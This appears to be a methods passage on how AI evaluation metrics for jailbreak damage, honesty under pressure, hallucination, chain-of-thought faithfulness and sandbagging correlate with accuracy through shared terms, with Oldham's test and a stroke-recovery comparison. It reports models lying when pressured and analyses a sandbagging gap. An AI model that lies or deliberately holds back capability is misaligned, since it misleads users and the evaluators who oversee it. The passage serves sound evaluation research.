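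An analyst who used absolute losses would therefore have reported that jailbreaks do less damage on hard problems. The relative tax is the better measure here. Models can rarely guess the answer to a maths problem, so the tax is roughly the share of solvable problems that the model can no longer solve. However, the tax is more sensitive to baseline error on hard tasks. The published margin of error is 1.7 points on level 5 and 0.4 on level 1. With a 20-point loss, these margins move the tax by about 2 points on level 5 and 0.3 on level 1.

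### Model capability

On a four-option test like WMDP, the guessing rate of 25 percent acts as a floor, which caps the tax at a higher level for models with better baselines. The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 had baselines of 69.5, 79.2 and 82.8 percent, so a fall to chance would be a tax of 64, 68 and 70 percent. An attack that reduced all three models to guessing would therefore seem to hurt the largest one most.

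The floor can also hide a real advantage. Suppose an attack removes 60 percent of the small model's accuracy above chance and 55 percent of the largest model's. The taxes are 0.60 × 44.5/69.5 and 0.55 × 57.8/82.8, both 38.4 percent, even though the larger model is more resistant. A null result therefore needs the same check as a positive one. If shared terms alone would produce a positive correlation, an observed correlation of zero is evidence of a negative relationship. Dividing by BaseUtil − 25 removes the floor if a model without knowledge guesses evenly among the options.

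However, the 6-point gap between the caps is too small to mask a large advantage. GSM8K has no comparable floor, and taxes there were similarly high for most attacks at all three sizes. With about 1,000 questions per test, baseline error is also too small to matter much. The conclusion that size gives little protection probably holds for these Llama models and attacks.

Among recent Claude models, the more capable ones lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks on five biology and science tests. The average relative loss fell from 33.1 percent for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7 percent for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, and the absolute loss fell from 20.4 to 7.1 points. Errors in the shared baseline can't explain this trend, because they would make stronger models seem to lose more. Correcting for chance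 makes the trend steeper. On WMDP, Haiku 4.5 lost 47 percent of its accuracy above chance and Opus 4.6 with thinking lost 3 percent. Because the strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced that model's accuracy by only 2 percent, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

Measuring the tax in points and measuring it as a share of the baseline score rank the models differently on one of the five tests, CloningScenarios. Haiku 4.5 fell from 57.6 to 39.7 percent, and Opus 4.6 with thinking fell from 97.0 to 73.2. Opus, the stronger model, lost more points (23.8 against 17.9) but a smaller share of its score (25 percent against 31). Scores on this test move in steps of 3 points, which fits a test of 33 questions. All 28 jailbreaks share the same baseline, so averaging over them doesn't remove the baseline's error.

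To measure how much reasoning a test requires, Zhu and colleagues subtract accuracy without reasoning from that same best baseline accuracy. They then compare this reasoning gap with the relative loss under jailbreaks, which is calculated from the same baseline. For their three strongest models, the rank correlation is 0.90 across the five tests. Suppose the true baseline of Opus 4.6 with thinking on CloningScenarios were 85 percent instead of 97. Its reasoning gap there would shrink from 33 to 21 points, and its loss from 25 to 14 percent. Averaging the gap over all the models dilutes this error, but the error still pushes the correlation upwards. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, which seems right for five tests.

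## Checking honesty, hallucination and reasoning-faithfulness scores

Scores for honesty, hallucination and the faithfulness of written reasoning are meant to describe how a model behaves, regardless of what it knows. But each score still overlaps with accuracy. Honesty scores depend on the belief that a statement contradicts, hallucination scores on which questions the model got wrong, and faithfulness scores on the model's answer.

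### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

MASK tests whether a model will say something it doesn't believe. Ren and colleagues built 1,500 examples around factual propositions with known answers, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement about the proposition. Neutral prompts ask for the same fact directly three times, and yes/no propositions also have two related questions. If all the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another language model judges which position each answer takes.

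The honesty score compares the model's belief with its statement under pressure, while the accuracy score compares that belief with the truth. The honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of examples with a lie, so neither evasive answers nor missing beliefs lower it. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that missing beliefs lower the accuracy score because they count as incorrect.

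Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but to lie more often. Training compute's Spearman correlation, which uses the models' ranks instead of their scores, was +0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty.

### Missing beliefs raise the honesty score

Suppose two models each lie on half of the questions where they hold a belief, and 80 percent of each model's beliefs are correct. They differ only in how often they hold a belief.

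| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a consistent belief | 60% | 90% |
| Lies, as a share of all questions | 30% | 45% |
| Honesty score | 70 | 55 |
| Accuracy score | 48 | 72 |

Model B scores 15 points lower on honesty, although it is no more inclined to lie. Across any number of such models, honesty and accuracy would correlate at exactly −1, because both would depend only on the share of questions on which a model has a belief.

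Real models do differ in this way. Ren and colleagues show that larger models pass the consistency check more often, which links the honesty score to training compute even though the formula doesn't include compute. On the test's public leaderboard, *MASK*, Scale Labs acknowledges that the score rises for models whose beliefs are unclear, and reports that about 25 to 35 percent of responses are evasive or lack a belief.

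Ren and colleagues' results for 32 models show the effect at its most extreme. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest, has the highest honesty score, 86.9. It gave an honest answer in only 13.9 percent of examples and lied in 13.1 percent. Its answers in the other 73 percent were evasive or had no belief behind them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave honest answers in 47.6 percent of examples, more than any other model, but its honesty score is 73.4.

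Across all 32 models, accuracy correlates at −0.70 with the honesty score but at +0.21 with the percentage of honest answers (+0.08 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet). So the more accurate models lied more and were less often evasive or without a belief, but they didn't give fewer honest answers.

At least part of the trend is not an artefact. If the tendency to lie were constant, honest answers would have become more common at the same rate as lies, and they didn't. GPT-4o, for example, gave a definite answer, either honest or a lie, in 66.3 percent of examples, compared with 27 percent for Llama 3.2 1B. If GPT-4o had lied in the same share of its definite answers as the smaller model, it would have lied in about 32 percent of examples, but it lied in 44.5 percent. For this pair, the larger number of definite answers accounts for about 19 of the 31 percentage points of extra lying. Some of those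 19 points may also reflect behaviour, because a model can give more definite answers by evading less under pressure.

Errors by the judge may slightly strengthen the negative correlation. In a sample of 150 examples, the automated verdict agreed with the researchers' labels 86.4 percent of the time. For a yes/no proposition, misreading the model's belief reverses the verdict on whether a statement is a lie. Of the 32 models, 26 lied more often than they answered honestly, so misread beliefs would make most of them look more honest on balance. Misreading also tends to lower the accuracy score of a model whose beliefs are mostly correct.

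### Scores that count only questions with a belief

The obvious correction is to drop the examples in which a model has no belief. When Ren and colleagues did this in an appendix, the correlation between compute and honesty was weaker but still negative. They found no correlation when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied even once. But this stricter test penalises erratic models, so it isn't a neutral correction. It raised the lie rate of Llama 3.2 1B from 13.1 to 35.8 percent, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 26.6 to 42.1 percent.

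A reader of the announcement by Ren and colleagues suggested dividing the number of honest answers by the total number of honest answers and lies, which also excludes evasive answers. The reader calculated that this weakened the correlation between honesty and accuracy from −0.72 to −0.57. The table of 32 models gives almost the same correlations, −0.70 and −0.54.

One of the researchers replied that they had kept the original score because dropping different examples for each model might make the comparison unfair. This concern is reasonable, since a small model may hold consistent beliefs only about well-known facts, and models may lie more or less readily about those than about obscure ones. An evaluator could avoid the problem by comparing two models only on the questions where both hold a belief, or by using the 274 of the 1,000 public examples that state the facts in the prompt. MASK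 doesn't elicit beliefs for these examples, so missing beliefs can't cause a trend among them.

Some evidence suggests that the corrected score is the better measure of honesty. Ren and colleagues separately estimated how much each model valued honest actions, based on its choices between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that valued honesty more lied less, and this relationship was stronger when they left out examples where the model had no belief.

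Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives both versions of the score for its programming model, CWM, and three others. The two versions differ only in how they treat missing beliefs, so dividing the lower implied lie rate by the higher gives the share of examples in which a model held a belief. For CWM without visible reasoning, the lie rates are 47.4 and 55.2 percent, so it held a belief in 47.4/55.2, or 86 percent, of examples.

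| Model | Honesty score | Score on questions with a belief | Implied share with a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.5 | 49.8 | 93% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52.0 | 48.4 | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.7 | 87.3 | 89% |
| CWM, final answer only | 52.6 | 44.8 | 86% |
| CWM, with reasoning shown | 62.7 | 55.5 | 84% |

CWM's final answers are slightly more honest than Qwen3-Coder's on the ordinary score, but 3.6 points less honest on the corrected score, where they are the lowest in the table. The margins of error are about 3 points, so neither ranking is secure. The correction is small for gpt-oss-120b because excusing some cases raises the score little when a model rarely lies.

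Meta bases its discussion on the corrected score. The UK AI Security Institute's implementation of the *MASK* test includes the correction but leaves it off by default, so anyone comparing published honesty scores should check which version each evaluator used.

Among newer models, the relationship between honesty scores and capability has changed. *Smarter Models Lie Less* compared scores on the public leaderboard with three capability benchmarks and found correlations of +0.15 for Humanity's Last Exam, +0.52 for ARC-AGI-1 and +0.47 for LiveBench, each based on 24 to 28 models. Only the first has a confidence interval that includes zero. If more capable models hold more consistent beliefs, missing beliefs can't explain a positive correlation, because they would lower the correlation. Evasion could explain it, since the leaderboard doesn't show how much of a high score comes from evasive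 answers. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that most of seven recent models remain on or below the original trend line, but two are much more honest than it predicts.

Ren and colleagues wrote in their announcement that they were confident only that honesty does not improve with scale, not that it declines. The corrected scores support this weaker claim for the models they tested. The later results suggest that the lack of improvement depended on how developers were training models at the time.

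### Honesty minus accuracy

An analyst might subtract accuracy from an honesty score to remove the effect of knowledge. For the 32 models in the MASK table, this difference correlates at −0.95 with accuracy.

Almost any set of honesty scores would have given a similar result. The standard deviation is 17.8 points for accuracy and 11.9 for honesty. If honesty and accuracy were unrelated, the general formula for the correlation between a difference and its baseline would give −0.83. With these standard deviations, the correlation can't be closer to zero than −0.74, however honesty and accuracy are related.

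Subtracting accuracy from honesty removes the effect of knowledge only if knowledge raises both scores equally. In this table, honesty falls by 0.47 points on average for each additional point of accuracy, so honesty minus accuracy falls by 1.47. The subtraction therefore triples the dependence on knowledge. Keeping honesty and accuracy as separate variables in a regression avoids this.

Subtracting accuracy from honesty can also give absurd rankings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports an honesty score of 93.53 and an accuracy of 85.41 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, and 60.09 and 50.12 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference is 8.1 for Claude and 10.0 for Qwen, which ranks Qwen as more honest even though it scored 33 points lower on honesty.

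### Confidence minus accuracy

Some researchers use "honesty" to mean that a model's confidence matches its ability. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sets the target that a model's confidence on each question should equal its expected accuracy on that question. Overconfidence is then confidence minus accuracy, so accuracy again enters the score with a minus sign. If every model reported 80 percent confidence on everything, a model with 40 percent accuracy would be overconfident by 40 points, and one with 80 percent accuracy would be overconfident by zero. Overconfidence and accuracy would then correlate at −1 across models.

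Psychologists have long disagreed about the same pattern in people. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people with the lowest test scores overestimated themselves the most. They argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice their mistakes. Critics replied that the pattern will appear even without this effect if self-estimates are only loosely related to scores. Suppose everyone believes they are at the 65th percentile. People in the bottom quarter, who average the 12.5th percentile, then overestimate themselves by 52.5 points on average, while those in the top quarter underestimate themselves by 22.5.

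The low scorers in this example do misjudge their performance, but they have no less insight than anyone else. Evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation would have to show that low scorers' estimates follow their performance less closely than high scorers' do. The average difference between estimate and score can't show this. An analyst of language models would also need to check how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones at each level of ability.

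Measurement error makes the problem worse. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* estimates a model's accuracy on each question from a limited sample of answers. Suppose a model's confidence always equals its true chance of success, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. If the evaluator samples ten answers per question, overconfidence will still correlate at −0.41 with measured accuracy, because the model will seem overconfident on questions where, by chance, fewer of its sampled answers were correct than expected.

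### Two ways to score hallucination

A model hallucinates when it gives a false answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) test this with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. They tell each model to answer only if it is confident, because not answering is better than being wrong. A grading model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

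The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Both measures depend on accuracy, which determines the denominator of the hallucination rate and is the first term of the net score. Here are two models that each answer 20 percent of all questions incorrectly.

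| Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 33% | 20 |
| 68% | 20% | 12% | 62.5% | 48 |

When asked the same questions, both models give the same number of wrong answers. But the second model's hallucination rate is nearly twice as high, because the rate divides wrong answers by all the questions a model doesn't get right, and the second model has fewer of those.

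The hallucination rate can be defended as a measure of what Jackson and colleagues want to know, which is how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. The first model didn't know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and answered 20 of those wrongly, while the second didn't know 32 and also answered 20 wrongly. If two models each gave wrong answers to half of the questions they didn't know, both would have a rate of 50 percent. But their wrong answers as a share of all questions would be 30 percent at 40 percent accuracy and 16 percent at 68 percent accuracy, which would make the second model seem more cautious when it only knew more.

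The hallucination rate also has a statistical advantage. If a lucky draw of questions raises a model's accuracy, fewer responses remain in the rate's denominator, but the expected proportion of wrong answers among them stays the same. So if each model answers its own random set of questions, sampling error alone creates no correlation between the rate and accuracy, which is unusual for two measures that share a term.

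The net score doesn't have this advantage. If every model in a group truly answered 40 percent of questions correctly and 20 percent incorrectly, sampling error alone would make their net scores correlate with their accuracy at +0.87. Real differences between models add to this. For example, if models differed in accuracy but had the same hallucination rate, net score and accuracy would correlate perfectly. The net score is a reasonable summary of how useful a model's factual answers are, but its correlation with accuracy doesn't show whether knowledgeable models guess less. A model that refused every question would have a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

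The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell as a result. Removing questions that a model answered correctly doesn't change its hallucination rate. For example, a model with 60 correct answers, 20 incorrect ones and 20 refusals has a hallucination rate of 50 percent and a net score of 40. Removing 30 of the questions it got right leaves its hallucination rate at 50 percent but lowers its net score to 14.

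In this version, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22 percent of all questions incorrectly, which makes its hallucination rate about 69 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Those two figures imply that it answered about 59 percent of questions correctly and 5 percent incorrectly. (Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent.)

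Most of the difference in hallucination rate between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon comes from the models' behaviour. If Fable had given the same number of wrong answers but had only Carbon's accuracy, its rate would have been about 53 percent, still nearly five times Carbon's. Models with equal accuracy are even simpler to compare. In the original test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39 percent of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 percent, a difference that the shared denominator can't explain at all.

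Comparing Fable with a much weaker model shows why it is useful to publish both the hallucination rate and the share of all questions answered incorrectly. In the original test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 16 percent and a hallucination rate of 26 percent, so it answered about 22 percent of all questions incorrectly, the same share as Fable in the newer version. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ. Still, a reader given only the hallucination rates would expect far more false answers from Fable than from Haiku, while the shares alone don't show that Fable rarely declines to answer when it lacks the correct answer.

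### Answers with and without written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed testing this by asking a model the same multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning and counting how often its answer stays the same. If the answer doesn't change, the model didn't need the reasoning, which may be a justification for an answer it would have given anyway. A high rate of unchanged answers therefore counts as unfaithfulness.

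Lanham and colleagues tested one family of models, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks. Unfaithfulness fell as models grew to 13 billion parameters, then rose in larger models. They concluded that models seem to produce faithful reasoning on a task only when they are capable enough but not too capable. If this is right, developers who need reasoning they can trust may have to choose a less capable model.

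In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the test on three other model families. One of them, Pythia DPO, showed a similar V-shaped pattern, but with its lowest point at 1 billion parameters. They also noticed that weak models often choose the same letter regardless of what the options are. Such a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it looks unfaithful.

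To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, measured how often a model answering without written reasoning chose the same letter as before, and divided the unfaithfulness score by this rate. Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in unfaithfulness before the correction (R² = 0.025, a correlation magnitude of about 0.16) but most of it afterward (R² = 0.740, or about 0.86), with the more accurate models looking less faithful. They concluded that the measure is too closely tied to accuracy to be a good test of faithfulness.

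Two calculations that are not in either paper suggest where this link comes from. The first concerns the unfaithfulness score itself. Suppose a model has accuracy *a* with and without written reasoning, each question has four options, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three. Suppose also that the two answers are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help to predict the other once the correct option is known. Both answers are right with probability a². Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)², and then they match one time in three. The total rate of agreement is

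a² + (1 − a)²/3

The same-answer rate is 25 percent for a model that guesses (a = 0.25) and 81 percent for a model with 90 percent accuracy. Across seven models with accuracies of 25, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, the rate correlates with accuracy at 0.96. Accurate models give the same answer twice more often because two correct answers always match, whereas two wrong answers can differ. Even if the written reasoning fully determined the second answer, it would usually lead an accurate model to the same correct option.

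The second calculation gives the denominator, which is the rate at which a model repeats its letter after the options are shuffled. Suppose the model picks the correct option on the questions it knows, wherever that option appears, and the first letter on all the others. The correct option keeps its letter a quarter of the time, so the model repeats its letter on a quarter of the questions it knows and on all the others. If *a* is the model's accuracy, including lucky guesses, this rate is 1.25 − *a*. The last column of the table shows an unfaithfulness score of 80 percent divided by this rate.

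| Accuracy | Same letter after shuffling | Score of 0.80 after division |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.07 |
| 90% | 35% | 2.29 |

All three models change their answers equally often when they write out their reasoning, but the corrected measure makes the most accurate model look nearly three times as unfaithful as the least accurate. The denominator depends on accuracy only because weak models prefer certain letters. Without that preference, a model would repeat a letter 25 percent of the time whatever its accuracy, and the division would scale every model's score by the same factor.

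A preference for certain letters and agreement on correct answers could also combine to produce the original V-shape. Weak models would often give the same answer both times because they keep choosing the same letter, and strong models because they are usually right, so agreement would be lowest for models in between. Bentham and colleagues couldn't check whether this happened in the original study because its models are not public. In Llama 2, the only family they tested in which every model beat random guessing on all the benchmarks, unfaithfulness rose with size both before and after the correction. The letter preference is therefore not the whole explanation, although the effect of agreeing on correct answers remains after the correction.

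In defence of the measure, Lanham and colleagues found that its results tracked those of two tests that are more direct, in which they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. Bentham and colleagues also suggest that capable models may have absorbed the steps of common arguments during training and no longer need to write them down. If so, the measure would correctly show that the written reasoning is unnecessary. But unnecessary reasoning can still accurately describe how the model reached its answer, as when someone who knows that 12 × 12 is 144 writes out the multiplication.

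### Unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers

Accurate models look unfaithful in the test by Lanham and colleagues, but human judgements of individual answers point in the opposite direction. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analysed about 1,300 pieces of reasoning that four models wrote and human annotators labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 340 unfaithful ones, 233 (69 percent) led to wrong answers.

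Angdembay and colleagues compared detectors by their AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful case a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Marking every wrong answer as unfaithful scored 0.696, at least as good as any of the automatic measures they tried. Only a language model prompted to judge the reasoning did better, at 0.782. One standard measure removes individual reasoning steps and checks how much the answer changes. It scored 0.349, which is worse than guessing, so reversing its scores would have improved it.

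A detector can therefore look useful just by picking out wrong answers. To prevent this, Angdembay and colleagues tested the detectors separately on right and wrong answers. On right answers, the best automatic measures scored between 0.63 and 0.67 (two of them only when their scores were reversed), and the language-model judge scored 0.830. On wrong answers, no automatic measure was detectably better than guessing, and the judge scored 0.679.

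The same separation matters when evaluators compare models. In these data, annotators labelled 45 percent of the reasoning behind wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14 percent of the reasoning behind right ones. If both rates were the same for every model, the overall unfaithfulness rate would be 33 percent for a model with 40 percent accuracy and 17 percent for one with 90 percent accuracy. The more accurate model would seem about half as unfaithful, but only because it gave fewer wrong answers.

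## Testing a reported correlation against the value expected from shared terms

The evaluator with twenty models found a correlation of +0.50 between capability and the sandbagging gap, X − Y. Shared terms and measurement error alone would give a correlation of about +0.30, though that figure depends on what would be true if the claim were false.

### Deciding what "no relationship" means

It helps to state the claim without referring to the metric. "More capable models hold back more" could mean that they lose more points when they see the warning note, or that they lose a larger share of their score. If the claim is about points, "no relationship" means that every model loses the same number, but if it is about shares, every model loses the same fraction, so more capable models lose more points.

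The next step is to write both metrics in terms of their components and calculate the correlation under each meaning. The table shows the results for models whose true plain scores average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, with separate questions in each condition.

| If the claim were false | Expected correlation, 100 questions | Expected correlation, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
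| Every model loses the same number of points | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Every model loses one fifth of its score | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| The two scores are unrelated but equally spread | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Longer tests mainly affect the top row, where the correlation comes only from measurement error. With 1,000 questions, an observed correlation of 0.50 would be more than twice the value expected if the loss were a constant number of points, but below the value expected if it were a constant share. The same result could therefore support the claim about points and count against the claim about shares.

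To compare an observed correlation with a null value other than zero, statisticians usually apply Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), to both. For n independent models, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3). The evaluator's +0.50 becomes 0.55 and the expected +0.30 becomes 0.31. The difference is 0.24, and with twenty models the standard error is also 0.24. If the true correlation were +0.30, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in three. The evaluator would need about 70 models for the same difference to be significant at the 5 percent level.

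### Simulating the expected null correlation

A formula is enough in simple cases. If accuracies differ widely or the analysis drops some questions, it is safer to simulate the whole study:

1. Estimate each model's true baseline and hold these values fixed.
2. Subtract the same gap from every baseline, usually the average observed gap, to get the true scores in the other condition.
3. Draw each model's number of correct answers in each condition from a binomial distribution, which gives the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries. Use the real question counts.
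4. Calculate the gap and its correlation with capability exactly as the original analysis did, including any exclusions or ranking.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The average is the expected null correlation, and the spread shows how far chance alone can move a result.

For twenty models and an expected correlation of +0.30, Fisher's approximation puts 95 percent of results between about −0.16 and +0.66.

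Using the observed baselines as the true ones in step 1 would count error twice, because they already contain error and the simulation adds more. With 100 questions and a true standard deviation of 5 points, half of the observed variance is error, and using the observed scores would give an expected correlation of 0.41 instead of 0.50. Multiplying each model's distance from the average by the square root of the reliability, here 0.71, corrects the spread. Tu likewise found that large measurement errors may require an adjustment to the standard deviations. Tu's simulations occasionally produced impossible negative values because they drew scores from a normal distribution, whereas binomial counts are never negative.

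If both conditions use the same questions, the simulation in step 3 should instead give each question its own chance of success for each model, keep those chances the same in both conditions, and draw the answers one by one. In the earlier example, each model had a 90 percent chance on half of all possible questions and a 10 percent chance on the rest, and the halves differed between models. On a 100-question test, X still has a variance of 50, of which 25 comes from true ability, 16 from how well the chosen questions happen to suit each model, and 9 from chance in the answers. The first two parts are the same in both conditions and cancel in the gap, which leaves a variance of 9 + 9 = 18 from chance in the answers. The expected correlation is therefore 9/√(50 × 18) = 0.30 instead of 0.50.

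*Individualised prediction of longitudinal change in multimodal brain imaging* makes a similar comparison. For one brain network, the researchers expected a correlation of −0.49 between the value in the first scan and the change by the second if only noise differed between scans. They observed −0.63 and concluded that some real change may have occurred, with higher starting values tending to fall. They estimated the noise by comparing split halves of the data. If both halves came from the same visit, this would miss errors that differ between visits, and the expected correlation should have been more negative. Splitting an AI benchmark in half could similarly miss an error that affects a whole run, such as a wrong setting.

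### Why shuffling usually tests the wrong null

A popular shortcut is to shuffle Y among the models many times and recalculate the correlation each time. Shuffling pairs each model's plain score with another model's score under the warning note. This removes the correlation between X and Y, so the gap correlates with X at sX/√(sX² + sY²) on average, or 0.71 if the spreads are equal. That is the value in the bottom row of the table, which assumes that a model's score with the note is unrelated to its ability. Rejecting that assumption tells us little, because hardly anyone believes it.

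Shuffling can reverse the conclusion. With 1,000 questions per condition, an observed correlation of 0.50 is well above the 0.21 expected from a constant gap but below a shuffled value of 0.71. An evaluator who compares it with the shuffled value might report that more capable models hide less.

Shuffling the computed gaps instead of Y has the opposite fault. It separates each gap from the error in its own baseline, so the shuffled correlations average zero and the test does not account for coupling.

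Frets had good reason to re-pair head lengths and breadths, because he was asking whether the two were related at all. When two scores are bound to be related, the simulation should preserve that relation and remove only the disputed one. *Frontoparietal network activation is associated with motor recovery in ischemic stroke patients* used a similar approach to test whether changes in brain activity accompanied improvements in movement, or whether both merely depended on how badly the stroke had affected the patient at the start. It kept the real first movement scores and brain measurements and generated only the later movement scores, using a rule that ties recovery to the first score.

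### Oldham's test

Oldham's 1962 test needs neither a simulation nor an estimate of measurement error. It correlates the difference D = Y − X with the average of the two scores, M = (X + Y)/2, instead of with X. The covariance of Y − X with X + Y is var(Y) − var(X), because the other terms cancel. Oldham's correlation is therefore zero exactly when the two variances are equal, whatever the correlation between X and Y:

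corr(D, M) = (sY² − sX²) / √((sX² + sY²)² − 4r²sX²sY²)

If every model has the same true gap and both scores contain the same amount of error, the variances are equal and the expected value is zero.

In a hypothetical sample of 20 models, X has a standard deviation of 12 points, Y has a standard deviation of 8, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The variance of D is 144 + 64 − 153.6 = 54.4, and the plain correlation between D and X is (6.4 − 12)/√54.4 = −0.76. For Oldham's test, the numerator is 64 − 144 = −80 and the denominator is √(208² − 153.6²) = 140.3, so the correlation is −0.57. With 20 models, p is about 0.01.

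Lega and colleagues describe an alternative that compares the plain correlation with −√((1 − r)/2), the value expected when the two scores have equal spreads. The observed correlation of −0.76 differs from the expected value of −0.32 (p ≈ 0.006, using Fisher's transformation), so the two methods agree.

Both results mean that the spread has narrowed, but the evaluator still has to explain why. For example, a warning note that made every model hold back exactly one third of its score would by itself reduce the standard deviation from 12 to 8.

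Unequal errors can also change the spread. With a constant true gap and a standard deviation of 5 points in the true scores, Oldham's correlation is −0.29 near 50 percent accuracy when X comes from 100 questions and Y from 400. Errors can be unequal even when the question counts are equal. If a note lowered every model from about 90 to about 50 percent, the error variance on 100 questions would rise from 9 to 25, and Oldham's correlation would be +0.24.

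The correlation r between X and Y can be used to check this explanation. If the true gap is constant and the errors are independent, r can't exceed the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, apart from sampling error. In the example with 20 models, that limit is 8/12 = 0.67 and r is 0.8, which is evidence that unequal error isn't the whole explanation. With so few models, though, r could exceed the limit by chance.

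Real variation in the effect is harder to deal with. If true gaps differ between models for reasons unrelated to capability, they add variance to Y. If true baselines and true changes are unrelated and both have a standard deviation of 5 points, Oldham's correlation is +0.45 even with perfect measurement, because the average of X and Y contains half of the change. Chiolero and colleagues point out that the method estimates how change relates to the value midway through, not to the baseline. In their simulated children, the true correlation between change and baseline was 0.6. Under their settings, Oldham's correlation works out at about 0.72 with small measurement errors and 0.35 with large ones.

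Ceilings are a third problem. Hope and colleagues simulated patients whose starting scores were spread evenly along a 66-point scale. Every patient gained 33 points, but any score above 66 was recorded as 66. This ceiling reduced the spread of the final scores, and baseline correlated with improvement at −0.90. Oldham's correlation for such data is about −0.81, so the test would strongly indicate a relationship that the ceiling alone produced. A floor at the guessing rate would produce the same kind of false relationship in a test of sandbagging.

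### The dispute over recovery after stroke

Hope and colleagues built that simulation to challenge the proportional recovery rule, and the debate that followed is the best-documented test of these ideas. According to Chong and colleagues, the rule dates from 2008, when Prabhakaran and colleagues reported that most patients regained about 70 percent of the points they had lost on the Fugl-Meyer scale, which scores arm movement from 0 to 66. A patient who starts at 26 has lost 40 points, so the rule predicts a gain of 28 and a final score of 54. Some patients with severe impairments regained much less, and researchers usually analysed these "non-fitters" separately.

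Later studies reported that first scores explained 80 to 90 percent or more of the variation in recovery. Hope and colleagues observed that if final outcomes were really that predictable, therapy could make little difference to the patients who fit the rule.

The critics objected that these figures exaggerated how well anyone could predict a patient's final score. In one dataset of 30 patients, the first score correlated at 0.80 with the final score and −0.49 with improvement. Removing seven non-fitters made improvement look more predictable, strengthening its correlation with the first score to −0.95, but the correlation between the first and final scores fell slightly, to 0.75.

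Hope and colleagues argued that a ceiling on scores can make quite different patterns of recovery look proportional. In the simulation where everyone gained 33 points, shuffling the final scores among the patients barely changed the correlation with improvement, from −0.90 to −0.88. Other critics, Hawe and colleagues, drew each final score at random between the patient's first score and the maximum. This "random" recovery also looked proportional, with patients regaining 50 percent of their loss on average. Hope and colleagues claimed only that the studies had not demonstrated the rule, not that it was wrong.

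In 2022 Goldsmith and colleagues defended the rule using the ratio of final to initial variance, a version of Oldham's test. They applied it to the patients classed as recoverers in three datasets. The last three columns below follow from their published ratios and correlations.

| Dataset | Variance ratio | First and final score | First score and change | Expected if spreads were equal | Oldham's correlation |
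|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stinear and Byblow | 0.39 | 0.73 | −0.79 | −0.37 | −0.58 |
| Winters | 0.07 | 0.59 | −0.97 | −0.45 | −0.91 |
| Zarahn | 0.13 | 0.75 | −0.95 | −0.35 | −0.88 |

The 95 percent intervals for the variance ratio all lie well below 1, with the highest reaching 0.54. If everyone truly gained the same amount, unequal measurement error could not explain the narrowing. The correlation between first and final scores would be at most 0.62, 0.26 and 0.36 in the three datasets under that explanation, and the observed correlations are all higher.

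The ceiling remained a possible explanation. Goldsmith and colleagues repeatedly fitted several models of recovery to 80 percent of the patients and used them to predict the final scores of the rest. A model with a constant gain and a ceiling predicted worse than the proportional rule in all three datasets, and more flexible curves did no better than the rule. Goldsmith and colleagues also reduced the concern about removing non-fitters. In the Stinear and Byblow data, a magnetic stimulation test of the nerve pathway to the arm had identified the non-recoverers, so the classification didn't depend on how they recovered.

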